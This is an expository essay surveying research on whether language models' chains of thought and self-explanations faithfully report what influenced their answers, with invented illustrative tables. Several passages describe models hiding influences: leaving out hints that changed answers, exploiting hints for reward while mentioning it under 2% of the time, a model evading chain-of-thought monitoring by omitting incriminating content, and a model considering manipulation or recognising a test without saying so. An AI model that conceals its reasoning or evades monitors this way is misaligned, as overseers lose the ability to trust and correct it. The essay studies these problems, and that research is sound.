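A researcher can ask a language model the same question with and without a hint, starting a new conversation each time so that the model has no record of the other attempt. The researcher can then see whether the hint changed a particular answer and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't do this with their shoppers, so they couldn't tell which shoppers' choices had been changed by the position of the stockings.

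Suppose the question is which planet has the shortest day: Earth, Jupiter, Mars or Saturn. In the second conversation, the researcher adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Saturn. These are invented results:

| Prompt | Chain of thought | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Gas giants spin fastest. Jupiter takes just under ten hours and Saturn a little longer. | Jupiter |
| Question with hint | Saturn is a gas giant, and gas giants spin fast. It takes about ten and a half hours, far less than Earth or Mars. | Saturn |

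Everything in the second chain of thought is true, but it doesn't mention Jupiter, which is the correct answer, or the professor, without whom the model would have chosen Jupiter.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the usual scoring rule. The researcher hints at an option picked at random from those the model didn't choose without the hint. Only questions on which the model switches to that option count, because the hint made no visible difference to the others. A chain of thought passes if it mentions the hint in any wording. If the model switches to the hinted option on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 chains, it scores 25%.

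Most of the studies below test the chain of thought, which the model writes before it answers. Researchers can also test an explanation requested after the answer, and a model may do well on one test and badly on the other.

### The first tests

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave the model worked examples before each question and reordered the options in these examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the order of the options in their chains of thought, and they wrote detailed arguments even for wrong answers.

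A model might pick up a pattern in the order of the options without representing it in a form it could put into words. This is less likely when the hint is a sentence that states an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint, some of which stated an answer explicitly, to test two reasoning models, which developers have trained with rewards to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

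*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two further findings from Chen and colleagues. Rewarding a model for correct answers made it acknowledge hints somewhat more often, but the improvement soon levelled off. When models learned in training to exploit hints to earn rewards, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Training can therefore make a model depend more on a hint without making it mention the hint in its reasoning.

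### Newer models

Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose developers have released their parameters. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each kind. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. The share of chains of thought that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

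Comparing rates between studies that used different graders is risky. When Young graded the same 10,276 chains in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rise from 39% to about 90% for DeepSeek's models within a year may therefore not show that the models improved. The rate also depends on the kind of hint. In a study by Chrisanna Cornish and Anna Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

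Most users read the final answer and may never look at the chain of thought. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains in Young's study acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so someone who read only the final answers would usually not have learned that there was a hint. Young infers that models recognise the hint's influence internally and suppress it in what they write for the user. That goes beyond the evidence, since a final answer is usually short and leaves out most of the reasoning. A keyword count also can't distinguish "the professor says Saturn, so I'll go with that" from "the professor says Saturn, but I'll check".

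*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, which a chain of thought passed only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the cue. The cues were a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics, and the questions included how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue either summarised the preference or gave raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. The researchers placed identical text either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, as if the model had just looked it up.

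All 15 open-weight models, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and also less often when the cue came from a tool. The gap for tool cues ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. This gap matters because models increasingly work as agents that read mailboxes and documents, where many of the influences on them arrive through tools.

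Some of the chains of thought that didn't mention the cue may have been accurate. Answers matched the user's preference in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition. Each scenario came with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cue when choosing a side would match it about half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only scenarios on which the model took no firm position without a cue. But that doesn't show that the cue determined which side the model took, and if it didn't, the chain had no such influence to report.

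These studies of 2026 models don't cover the leading closed ones, but OpenAI has published a more general assessment of its own. It uses "monitorability" to mean how well an observer can identify aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reported that Astra's monitorability was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information.

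OpenAI said that models like Astra could evade monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence came from tests in which researchers had told the model to try. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall, but still concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent. Their forecast depends on two admittedly imperfect proxies: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what the chain contains.

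### What an omission shows

Zaman and Srivastava object that leaving out a hint is different from denying its influence. The chain about Saturn contains no denial of the professor's influence, and no readable text could list everything that affected an answer. They suspect that many chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. If so, a researcher who generates enough chains for the same question should find one that mentions the hint.

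They tested this on three small models, with 128 chains per question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was in the formatting, such as a black square beside an option, generating more chains made little difference.

The chance that at least one chain mentions the hint rises with the number of attempts, even if no individual chain becomes more informative. If each chain has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Someone who reads a single chain will still find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. The models that Chen and colleagues tested don't seem to have omitted the hint for lack of space, because chains that omitted it tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

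Zaman and Srivastava also give evidence that a chain can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. They took chains that had left out the hint and replaced each with three dots, and the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings. The professor's opinion might lead a model to write about how fast Saturn spins, and that text might then lead it to answer Saturn. The chain would be a real step towards the answer, just as a shopper might have chosen the last pair of stockings because it felt sheerer, when it felt sheerer because of its position.

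This is a good reason not to dismiss such chains as decoration. But they would still mislead a reader about what would change the answer. She would think the model chose Saturn because of its speed, though the same facts had led it to Jupiter a moment earlier. Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful chain needn't describe every internal computation, but they require it to include all the critical causes, and the professor was one of them. They also estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought based central claims on treating the chain as an account of the model's reasoning. A language model classified the papers, so the exact number is uncertain.

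Chance is a separate problem, because models usually pick each token partly at random and can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model answers Saturn in 30 of 100 runs without the hint and 60 of 100 with it. As with the students who said "Tide", the researcher can't tell which of the 60 answers depended on the hint. The chains of thought behind those that didn't could correctly leave out the professor.

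Researchers can reduce this variation by making the model always pick the most probable token, as Young did, and can measure the rest by rerunning the questions without a hint. If 6% of answers changed on a rerun, spread evenly over the other three options, about 2% would switch to the hinted option by chance. If hints changed 29% of answers, as they did in Young's study, chance would account for roughly one in fourteen of those changes, far too few to explain why the lowest-scoring model left out the hint 60% of the time.

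Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests don't suit self-explanations. They point out that a model's answer, besides varying randomly, can change because of a missing comma or an added "Please answer this question". A researcher who adds a sentence about a professor may therefore change the answer just by lengthening the prompt. They also note that models may ignore the input, for example by continuing to judge a text's sentiment after someone has removed every word that expresses sentiment.

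A researcher can control for sensitivity to wording by adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one saying that a Stanford professor enjoyed the question. If the model switches its answer to Saturn only when the professor endorses Saturn, the endorsement caused the switch. If a missing comma changes an answer, the comma is a cause, even though nobody would call it a reason. A model that ignores its input is not much of an objection either, because if an explanation cites certain words and the answer stays the same without them, that is evidence against the explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge.

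They propose asking whether explanations help people make better decisions. A doctor might find a model's arguments for a diagnosis useful however the model reached it. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs some test of faithfulness. Their paper is an opinion piece with no new experiments. Its best practical advice is to run each test many times and to measure sensitivity to wording separately.

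### Training a model to mention what mattered

Under the usual scoring rule, a model that mentioned every hint, including those that didn't affect its answer, would score 100%. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a measure called Phi-CCT, which also counts the cases in which a cue didn't change the answer.

They give the example of Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the researcher inserts "secretly" before "stays late", the model might answer that Jordan wanted to take the credit. Because the word changed the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

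Phi-CCT is the correlation between influence and mention across many such cases, with both coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The counts below are invented.

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Word changed the answer | a = 80 | b = 20 |
| Word didn't change the answer | c = 30 | d = 70 |

For yes-or-no variables, the correlation is:

Phi-CCT = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b) × (c + d) × (a + c) × (b + d))

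The score here is about 0.50. A score of 1 would mean that explanations mention exactly the words that changed the answer, and 0 would mean that whether an explanation mentions a word is unrelated to whether that word changed the answer. A model that always mentions the word, or never does, also scores 0.

The measure shares one weakness with the design, because it counts something as a cause only if the answer would have been different without it. A professor's opinion might strengthen an answer that the model would have given anyway. If the explanation mentions the professor, Phi-CCT counts this as an error.

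Cheah and colleagues tested explanations given after the fact. A model answered a question, then was given the question and its answer in a new conversation and explained the answer. During training, they rewarded the model when its explanation mentioned a cue that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't. They trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The cues were either randomly inserted words or hints such as a teacher's opinion.

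Both models started near zero. After training, Llama scored 0.536 on inserted words and 0.664 on hints, while Qwen scored 0.404 and 0.607. If the two kinds of error were equally common, a score of 0.664 would mean that mention and influence agreed in about 83% of cases. The improvement also carried over to question sets the models hadn't trained on, with scores of up to 0.691, but barely to a different kind of cue. After training on inserted words, Llama scored only 0.178 on hints, and Qwen showed no such transfer.

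In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a cue had changed their answer. The models learned to do this fairly well. But when asked to explain an answer, they still failed to mention the cue, and often wrote that it had not affected their decision. So a poor explanation doesn't show that a model lacks the information. The models resemble the students who accepted the word pairs as an influence only when asked about them directly.

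Some of these figures need caution. The paper gives the same pair of scores for hints, 0.664 and 0.607, in both the yes-or-no test and the test of explanations, which would be a remarkable coincidence. It is also unclear which decisions the explanations were compared with. Before training, the researchers recorded which cues changed the model's answers, but training can alter those answers. One part of the paper says that the final evaluation used the trained model's current decisions, and another says that it used the original ones. If it used the originals, a high score means that the explanations match how the model behaved before training.

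### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues at MIT (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to describe how its answer would change if a cue were removed. They based the correct descriptions on how the model behaved before training. Training altered that behaviour somewhat, so they could check whether the model described its old behaviour, as it had been trained to, or its new behaviour.

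The model answered without a chain of thought. It had to say whether its response would change without the cue, and if so, to what. This is the same kind of claim as the fourth one the tenant could make about her flat, that a longer commute would have changed her choice. Answering this question is also easier than giving a reason unprompted, because the question names the cue.

Guo and colleagues used three tasks and trained a separate model for each:

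- In the first, the model answered multiple-choice questions, and the cue was a hint giving one of the options.
- In the second, it judged whether the writer of a Reddit post had behaved badly, and the cue was an instruction that framed the story in the first or third person.
- In the third, it complied with or refused a request, and the cue was a description of the user, for example as a writer of fiction.

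Training minimised the sum of two quantities:

loss = error in the explanations + λ × drift in behaviour

The drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from their original values. λ sets how heavily training penalises this drift, and was 1 in the main experiments. Even with the penalty, some behaviour changed. For instance, the original model might answer A with a hint and B without it, so the training data would contain the explanation that removing the hint changes the answer from A to B. After training, the model might answer B both times, and the correct explanation would be that the answer doesn't change.

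Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model described its new behaviour in 79% of cases for the multiple-choice questions, 82% for the Reddit posts and 63% for the requests. The training data had not described the new behaviour. A model that had memorised the explanations would have tended to describe the old behaviour. Without training, Qwen3-8B gave the correct explanation only 14–18% of the time, even when given examples.

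Without the penalty, the result reversed, and the model's explanations matched its original behaviour better than its current behaviour. Its behaviour had also drifted much further. By the end of training on the multiple-choice questions, its answers with and without the hint both matched the original model's in only about 54% of cases, compared with 86% with the penalty. Guo and colleagues think that a model learns to describe itself when the explanations it trains on stay close enough to what it currently does. When they varied this agreement, the effect appeared once about 70% of the explanations were correct for the current model, and disappeared at 60% or below. They also found some evidence against this account when they changed the learning rate, so it is probably incomplete.

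To check whether the new behaviour was just easier to describe, the researchers trained a second copy of the original Qwen3-8B to explain the first model's new behaviour, as an observer control. The copy answered 78.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while the first model answered roughly 88% correctly about itself. This looks like privileged access, but the copy tended to describe its own current behaviour instead of the behaviour it had trained on, which would make it a poor observer of any other model. An observer without that tendency might do better.

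The explanations also matched behaviour that the model learned from other training. Guo and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions about invented things, without explanations. The model then described how its answers to those questions would change without the hint, and was right 90.5% of the time. A model trained to explain its answers but not trained on the nonsense questions predicted those changes no better than chance. This result meets one of Lindsey's conditions for grounding, that a description must change when the state it describes changes.

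For more direct evidence, the researchers intervened on the activations of the model they had trained on multiple-choice questions. They took two questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to only one of them. They copied activations from one question to the matching place in the other, one layer and token at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the answer and how far it moved the explanation. A value of 0 meant no effect, and 1 meant the output became what it would have been for the question the activations came from.

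Copies that moved the answer more also tended to move the explanation more, with a correlation of .89 across all the places tested. Some correlation is inevitable, because the model has to read the question before it can answer it or explain the answer. The correlation was .527 in the model trained without the penalty, even though that model's explanations didn't follow its current behaviour, which gives an idea of how much correlation is inevitable.

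## Language models whose reasons were trained in or can be observed inside

Morris and colleagues had to use people's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each consideration, and couldn't rule out that people already knew their own tastes from experience. With a language model, an experimenter can set those weights by training in a random preference. She can then ask the model about the preference in a new conversation, where it has no record of its choices, and inspect the computation behind both the choices and the answer.

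### Preferences set at random

In *Self-Interpretability*, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Each character faced one kind of choice, such as Macbeth buying a condo or Thor buying a refrigerator. Each choice was between two options that differed on five attributes, and the researchers gave each character a random weight from −100 to 100 for each attribute.

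Each character chooses the option with the higher weighted total. Suppose Macbeth's weight is −80 for size and 20 for natural light. A condo with the most space and light on offer scores −60 on these two attributes, and one with the least of both scores 0. If the condos are otherwise equal, he chooses the small, dark one. The models were trained on 50 choices per character and were never given the weights.

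A model that knew nothing about its own choices could still guess that people like big, bright homes, and it would often be right about ordinary preferences. It can't guess Macbeth's preferences this way, because his weights are random and he is as likely to prefer small condos as large ones. It also can't infer the weights by looking back at its choices, because it made those choices in other conversations.

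After training, the models made new choices, and the researchers fitted weights to those choices. The fitted weights correlated .84 with the assigned weights for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had mostly learned the preferences. The researchers then presented more choices and asked only how heavily the model was weighting each attribute. The stated weights correlated .54 with the fitted weights for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini.

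The models hadn't learned the assigned weights perfectly, so some of their original preferences might have survived, and common sense could then have helped them answer. To check, Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models the same questions. Their answers correlated only .10 and −.01 with the trained models' fitted weights.

The researchers also trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters, after which the models' reports about the other half correlated .74 and .75 with their choices. Reports also improved for 100 new characters, for whom the models had only their ordinary ideas about, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The correlation for these characters rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. But a model can use the same common knowledge to choose the cereal and to explain the choice, a problem that random weights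 guarded against for the earlier characters. Some of the improvement may also come from learning to use the scale. An untrained model might give noise a weight of 80 because noise matters a lot, when a preference for quiet should be −80.

Plunkett and colleagues point out that these figures are close to the .80 that Morris and colleagues found in people. The comparison is loose, because the human figure averages correlations calculated separately for each person, while the models' figures pool 500 weights from 100 characters.

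They take no position on whether the models introspect. A model might have learned that Macbeth likes small condos much as it learns any other fact about Macbeth, and used that fact both to choose condos for him and to report his preference. Or training might have produced two separate habits, one of choosing small condos for Macbeth and one of saying that he likes them. The reports would be equally accurate in both cases, but they would share a cause with the choices only in the first.

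### Choices learned before reports

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, David Atkinson, Plunkett and David Bau (2026) looked for such a shared cause. They repeated the experiment with the open-weight Qwen3 models, again using 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines, each with five random weights. They trained only adapters, small sets of extra parameters that modify a network's calculations while the original parameters stay fixed.

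The 32-billion-parameter model learned to make good choices before it could accurately report the weights behind them. In a copy saved early in training, the fitted weights correlated .82 with the assigned weights, but the stated weights correlated only .25 with the fitted ones. In a later copy, these correlations were .92 and .83. The model had trained only on choices, so its reports became accurate without anyone rewarding accurate reports.

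The researchers also compared five model sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them reached about .9 on choices, but only the largest showed signs of reporting the new preferences. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with reports that correlated negatively with their choices, a result Atkinson and colleagues can't explain.

A large model wasn't enough to ensure accurate reports. The researchers tried Google's Gemma 4 under 15 combinations of settings, and only runs with the 31-billion-parameter version produced both good choices and accurate reports. Other runs with good choices had poor reports. The researchers had also picked the settings for their main Qwen3 model partly because those settings produced accurate reports. The .83 therefore shows that training on choices can produce an accurate reporter, but not how often it does.

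The model normally had to report without a chain of thought. When the researchers let it reason first, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training instead of collapsing early on. The early copy may therefore have had the information but been unable to report it directly. With a chain of thought, a model could imagine a few choices and infer the weights from them, much as Bem thought people learn their own attitudes. But this was a single run, and the extra computation may have helped in some other way.

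Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the direct route depends on where the network stores the preference. The model has 64 layers, each working on the results of earlier ones. A preference that enters the calculation only in the late layers can still affect the choice between A and B, but it may arrive too late for whatever mechanism turns stored information into a report. When the researchers removed the adapter layer by layer, the accurate copy's choices changed five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate copy's, as this explanation predicts.

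They also tested the idea directly on the 14-billion-parameter model, which had reported poorly after training on all 40 of its layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, but the correlation between reports and choices was around zero or negative when they trained only later layers. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of the two copies because they deliberately changed where the network could store the preferences.

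### Comparing the computation behind a choice and a report

If choices and reports draw on the same stored preference, the parts of the adapter that matter for one should also matter for the other. The most direct way to find out which parts matter is to switch each one on separately and see how the output changes, but an adapter has far too many parts for that. Atkinson and colleagues therefore used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together:

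1. Turn the whole adapter up gradually from off to full strength, stopping at seven points.
2. At each point, calculate how quickly the model's output would change if a given part contributed slightly more, and multiply that by the part's actual contribution.
3. Average the results to get a score for how much the part moves the output towards that of the full adapter.
4. Do this once while the model is choosing and once while it is reporting, and compare the two lists of scores.

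They compared the lists using cosine similarity, which multiplies the two scores for each part, adds up the products, and divides the total by the length of each list. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared scores. Here are invented scores for two models with three parts each.

| Part | Choosing, both models | Reporting, model A | Reporting, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | 0 |
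| Second | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Each list has a length of 5. For model A, the similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or .96, because the same two parts contribute most to both tasks. For model B it is 0, because the part that produces its reports plays no role in its choices.

The researchers needed many models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. For each new character, they trained two small adapters, one on top of the early copy of the 32-billion-parameter model and one on top of the later copy. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well, but the one built on the later copy reported almost perfectly and the one built on the early copy reported poorly.

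The average similarity was .34 for the accurate reporters and .08 for the inaccurate ones, a difference of .26 (95% interval .16 to .36). In the accurate reporters, the parts that mattered most for choosing and for reporting were both in layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, the parts that mattered most for reporting were also in layer 38, but those that mattered most for choosing were 11 layers later.

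Attribution scores are only estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues checked them by switching on only the parts that had scored highest for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Restoring a given share of that effect took 8 to 12 times fewer parts in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones. This is some of the most direct evidence so far that a model's report about a preference can be grounded, in the weaker sense that the report and the choices have a common cause.

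However, the researchers had built every accurate reporter on the late copy and every inaccurate one on the early copy. The late copy had trained for much longer, so differences other than accuracy might have affected the similarity scores. To separate accuracy from training time, they compared characters within the early copy, which reported more accurately on some than on others. Across its 100 characters, the correlation between accuracy and similarity was only .197, with a 95% confidence interval from .006 to .375. By that estimate, similarity accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy.

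The scores also can't reliably classify a single model. If they follow a bell curve, about one in six accurate reporters would score below the average inaccurate one. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but come from a different source. They regard a high score as sufficient evidence of an accurate report, which seems too strong, because a network could use the same stored preference for both tasks and still reverse its sign in the report.

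Each of these preferences is a weighted sum of five attributes, with weights that a researcher built in and a model can state as five numbers. Nobody knows whether the method would work for a reason such as wanting to please the user, which may not be stored in one place and has no agreed scale.

### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Researchers have also compared models with outside observers, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers without first writing the answers out. For instance, a model might have to predict the second letter of the answer it would give if asked to continue a list of animals. They then trained a second model on the same number of facts about the first model's behaviour and compared their predictions on new kinds of question.

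Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. More training examples didn't close the gap. When the researchers later changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, its predictions matched its new behaviour (35.4%) more often than its old behaviour (21.7%).

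Binder and colleagues think the models may have simulated themselves, working out the animal internally and then its second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the name of a story's main character. Such a simulation gives a model information that its observer lacks, but only about what it would answer, not why. Likewise, the tenant could picture two flats and notice which she would take without knowing why.

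Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model could predict that a hint or an "Are you sure?" would change its answer, which is closer to reporting a reason. Llama no longer had an advantage in predicting itself. It was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Perhaps models change their answers in similar circumstances, for example when a question is hard, so an observer can learn the pattern. A model would also have to simulate two answers and compare them, which is harder than simulating one.

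Later results have been mixed. Siyuan Song and colleagues compared models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

Song and colleagues also found, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), that models judged their own sampling temperature no better than other models could. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a system picks each token. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) notes that a model asked to write a "factual" sentence generally reports a low temperature, so it seems to judge by the type of sentence. Software normally applies the temperature after the network has calculated its probabilities, so the network can detect it only from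 the text, which other models can read too. The result is a good reason to distrust models' reports of their temperature, but weak evidence about their reports of states the network itself computes.

In other experiments, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations and asked the model to learn the grouping from examples. The model's success seemed to show that it had access to its own activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, showed that a simple classifier given only the words of the sentences did at least as well. When they used groupings that no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would have reached by always giving the more common answer. A model could guess the original groupings without knowing anything about itself, as it could the ordinary preferences in Plunkett's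 experiment.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) comes closest to testing causal reports. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how they would respond if a prompt were different. They also trained each model on the same kind of data about the other. Training made both models much better at judging claims about themselves, but each was just as good at judging claims about the other. The MIT researchers' model, however, beat its flawed observer on a similar question. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) also reports that a model that shares the parameters of the one it judges was better at spotting bad behaviour than two larger models trained on the same data.

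*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable, which seems fair. The clearest successes involve short answers that the model can simulate, and tests of what would change an answer have given mixed results. Both findings matter to someone who wants to know a model's reasons.

### Noticing a planted state

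An experimenter can also plant a state in the network and test whether the model detects it. Lindsey did this with Claude models in experiments that Anthropic first published in October 2025. To find the activation pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

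Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to detect one. In the successful trials, the model reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own text. The injections also didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions.

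Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He forced the model to reply to an unrelated sentence with the word "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called it an accident. If he injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations before the forced word, the model more often said it had meant to, and made up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the pattern after the forced word had no such effect.

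The model's claim that it meant to say "bread" therefore depended partly on an earlier internal state, and was grounded to that extent. But the reason it gave was false, because the experimenter had put the word there. This resembles the case of a person who accepts a swapped photograph and praises the woman's dark hair, except that Lindsey also controlled the trace the model used to judge whether the choice was its own. A model can apparently use its earlier state to judge whether it intended something and still invent the reason.

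Singh and colleagues question whether models detect injections specifically or only notice that something is odd. They added a condition that left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had detected real injections much as Claude did, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. The models couldn't tell the two kinds of manipulation apart even when "the prompt was manipulated" was an available answer. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude model, so these results may not apply to it.

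Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often tell that something had happened but not what. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Claude Opus 4.1 did name the right concept in its successful trials. A general sense of oddness alone can't explain this, but an injected pattern also pushes the model towards saying the corresponding word, so a model that had detected only something odd might still name the right concept.

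### What a network computes and what it can report

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's description of how it had solved a problem with the computation itself. None of the tests with planted states had asked for such a description. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit, which together gave 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens.

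The training text contains many explanations of that method and probably none of the method the model used. The model thus gave the explanation that anyone would give for a sum, which is what Nisbett and Wilson accused people of doing. The woman multiplying 17 by 45 couldn't explain how she recalled that seven fives are thirty-five either, but she could say that she just knew it. The model instead described in detail steps it hadn't taken. If it had written out the carrying in a chain of thought before answering, the same description might well have been accurate.

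Ericsson and Simon held that people can report only what passes through short-term memory. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed a somewhat similar division within language models, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They claim that a model can report and reason with only a small part of what it represents at any moment, and that a much larger amount of processing is unavailable for either use.

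To find the reportable part, they developed the Jacobian lens, which measures how a slight change in a layer's activations would alter the model's tendency to produce each possible token, immediately or later in the text. They average this effect over a thousand prompts so that it reflects what an activation generally disposes the model to say, rather than how the model uses it in one context. The lens then gives a short list of words for new activations. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

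With these representations suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but struggled with more complex reasoning. This suggests that the representations help produce answers as well as descriptions, as a grounded report would require. The two paths in Haiku's addition might lie outside this reportable part, which would explain why Haiku described the schoolbook method instead, but that is a guess.

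The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the corresponding representations undid most of the improvement. This is further evidence that a model's reports and its behaviour can share a cause. Training a model to give better reasons can therefore change what it does, much as asking people for their reasons changed which jam they preferred.

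The researchers call the lens imperfect. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it would miss many reasons that take a phrase to express. A model may also leave out a reason it could report. In safety tests, the lens picked up words such as "leverage" and "fake", which suggested that the model was considering manipulation or had recognised it was being tested, even when its output mentioned neither.

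## What measurement theory requires before a self-report counts as evidence

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, which was poor evidence of how it had done the sum but quite good evidence of how schools teach addition. When a tenant tells a friend "It's ten minutes from work", her answer could likewise be evidence of what decided her choice, of what she thinks decides such choices in general, or of what she wants her friend to think of her. People who design psychological tests have the same problem, because they must work out what each score measures.

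### Three accounts of validity

The easiest way to check a measure is to compare it with a criterion, which is something people already trust. If a multiple-choice spelling test ranks children in the same order as a dictation does, a school can use the multiple-choice test, which is quicker. Nobody has a criterion like this for the tenant's reason. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) address cases in which no available criterion is fully adequate. They use the word "construct" for the attribute that the psychologist hopes to measure.

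Cronbach and Meehl imagine a "test X" that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If a psychologist only wants to predict sweating, that correlation is enough. If she claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, she needs more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. In the example, test X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. It is almost unrelated to social class and vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. On this account, a measure is valid to the extent that it fits a network of predictions about the construct. They called this a nomological network, from the Greek for "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*).

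If tenants' ratings of the commute's importance measure how much it matters to them, tenants who give high ratings should accept a worse kitchen for a shorter journey and turn down more flats as the journey gets longer. The ratings shouldn't depend much on whether a tenant tends to give high numbers whatever the question.

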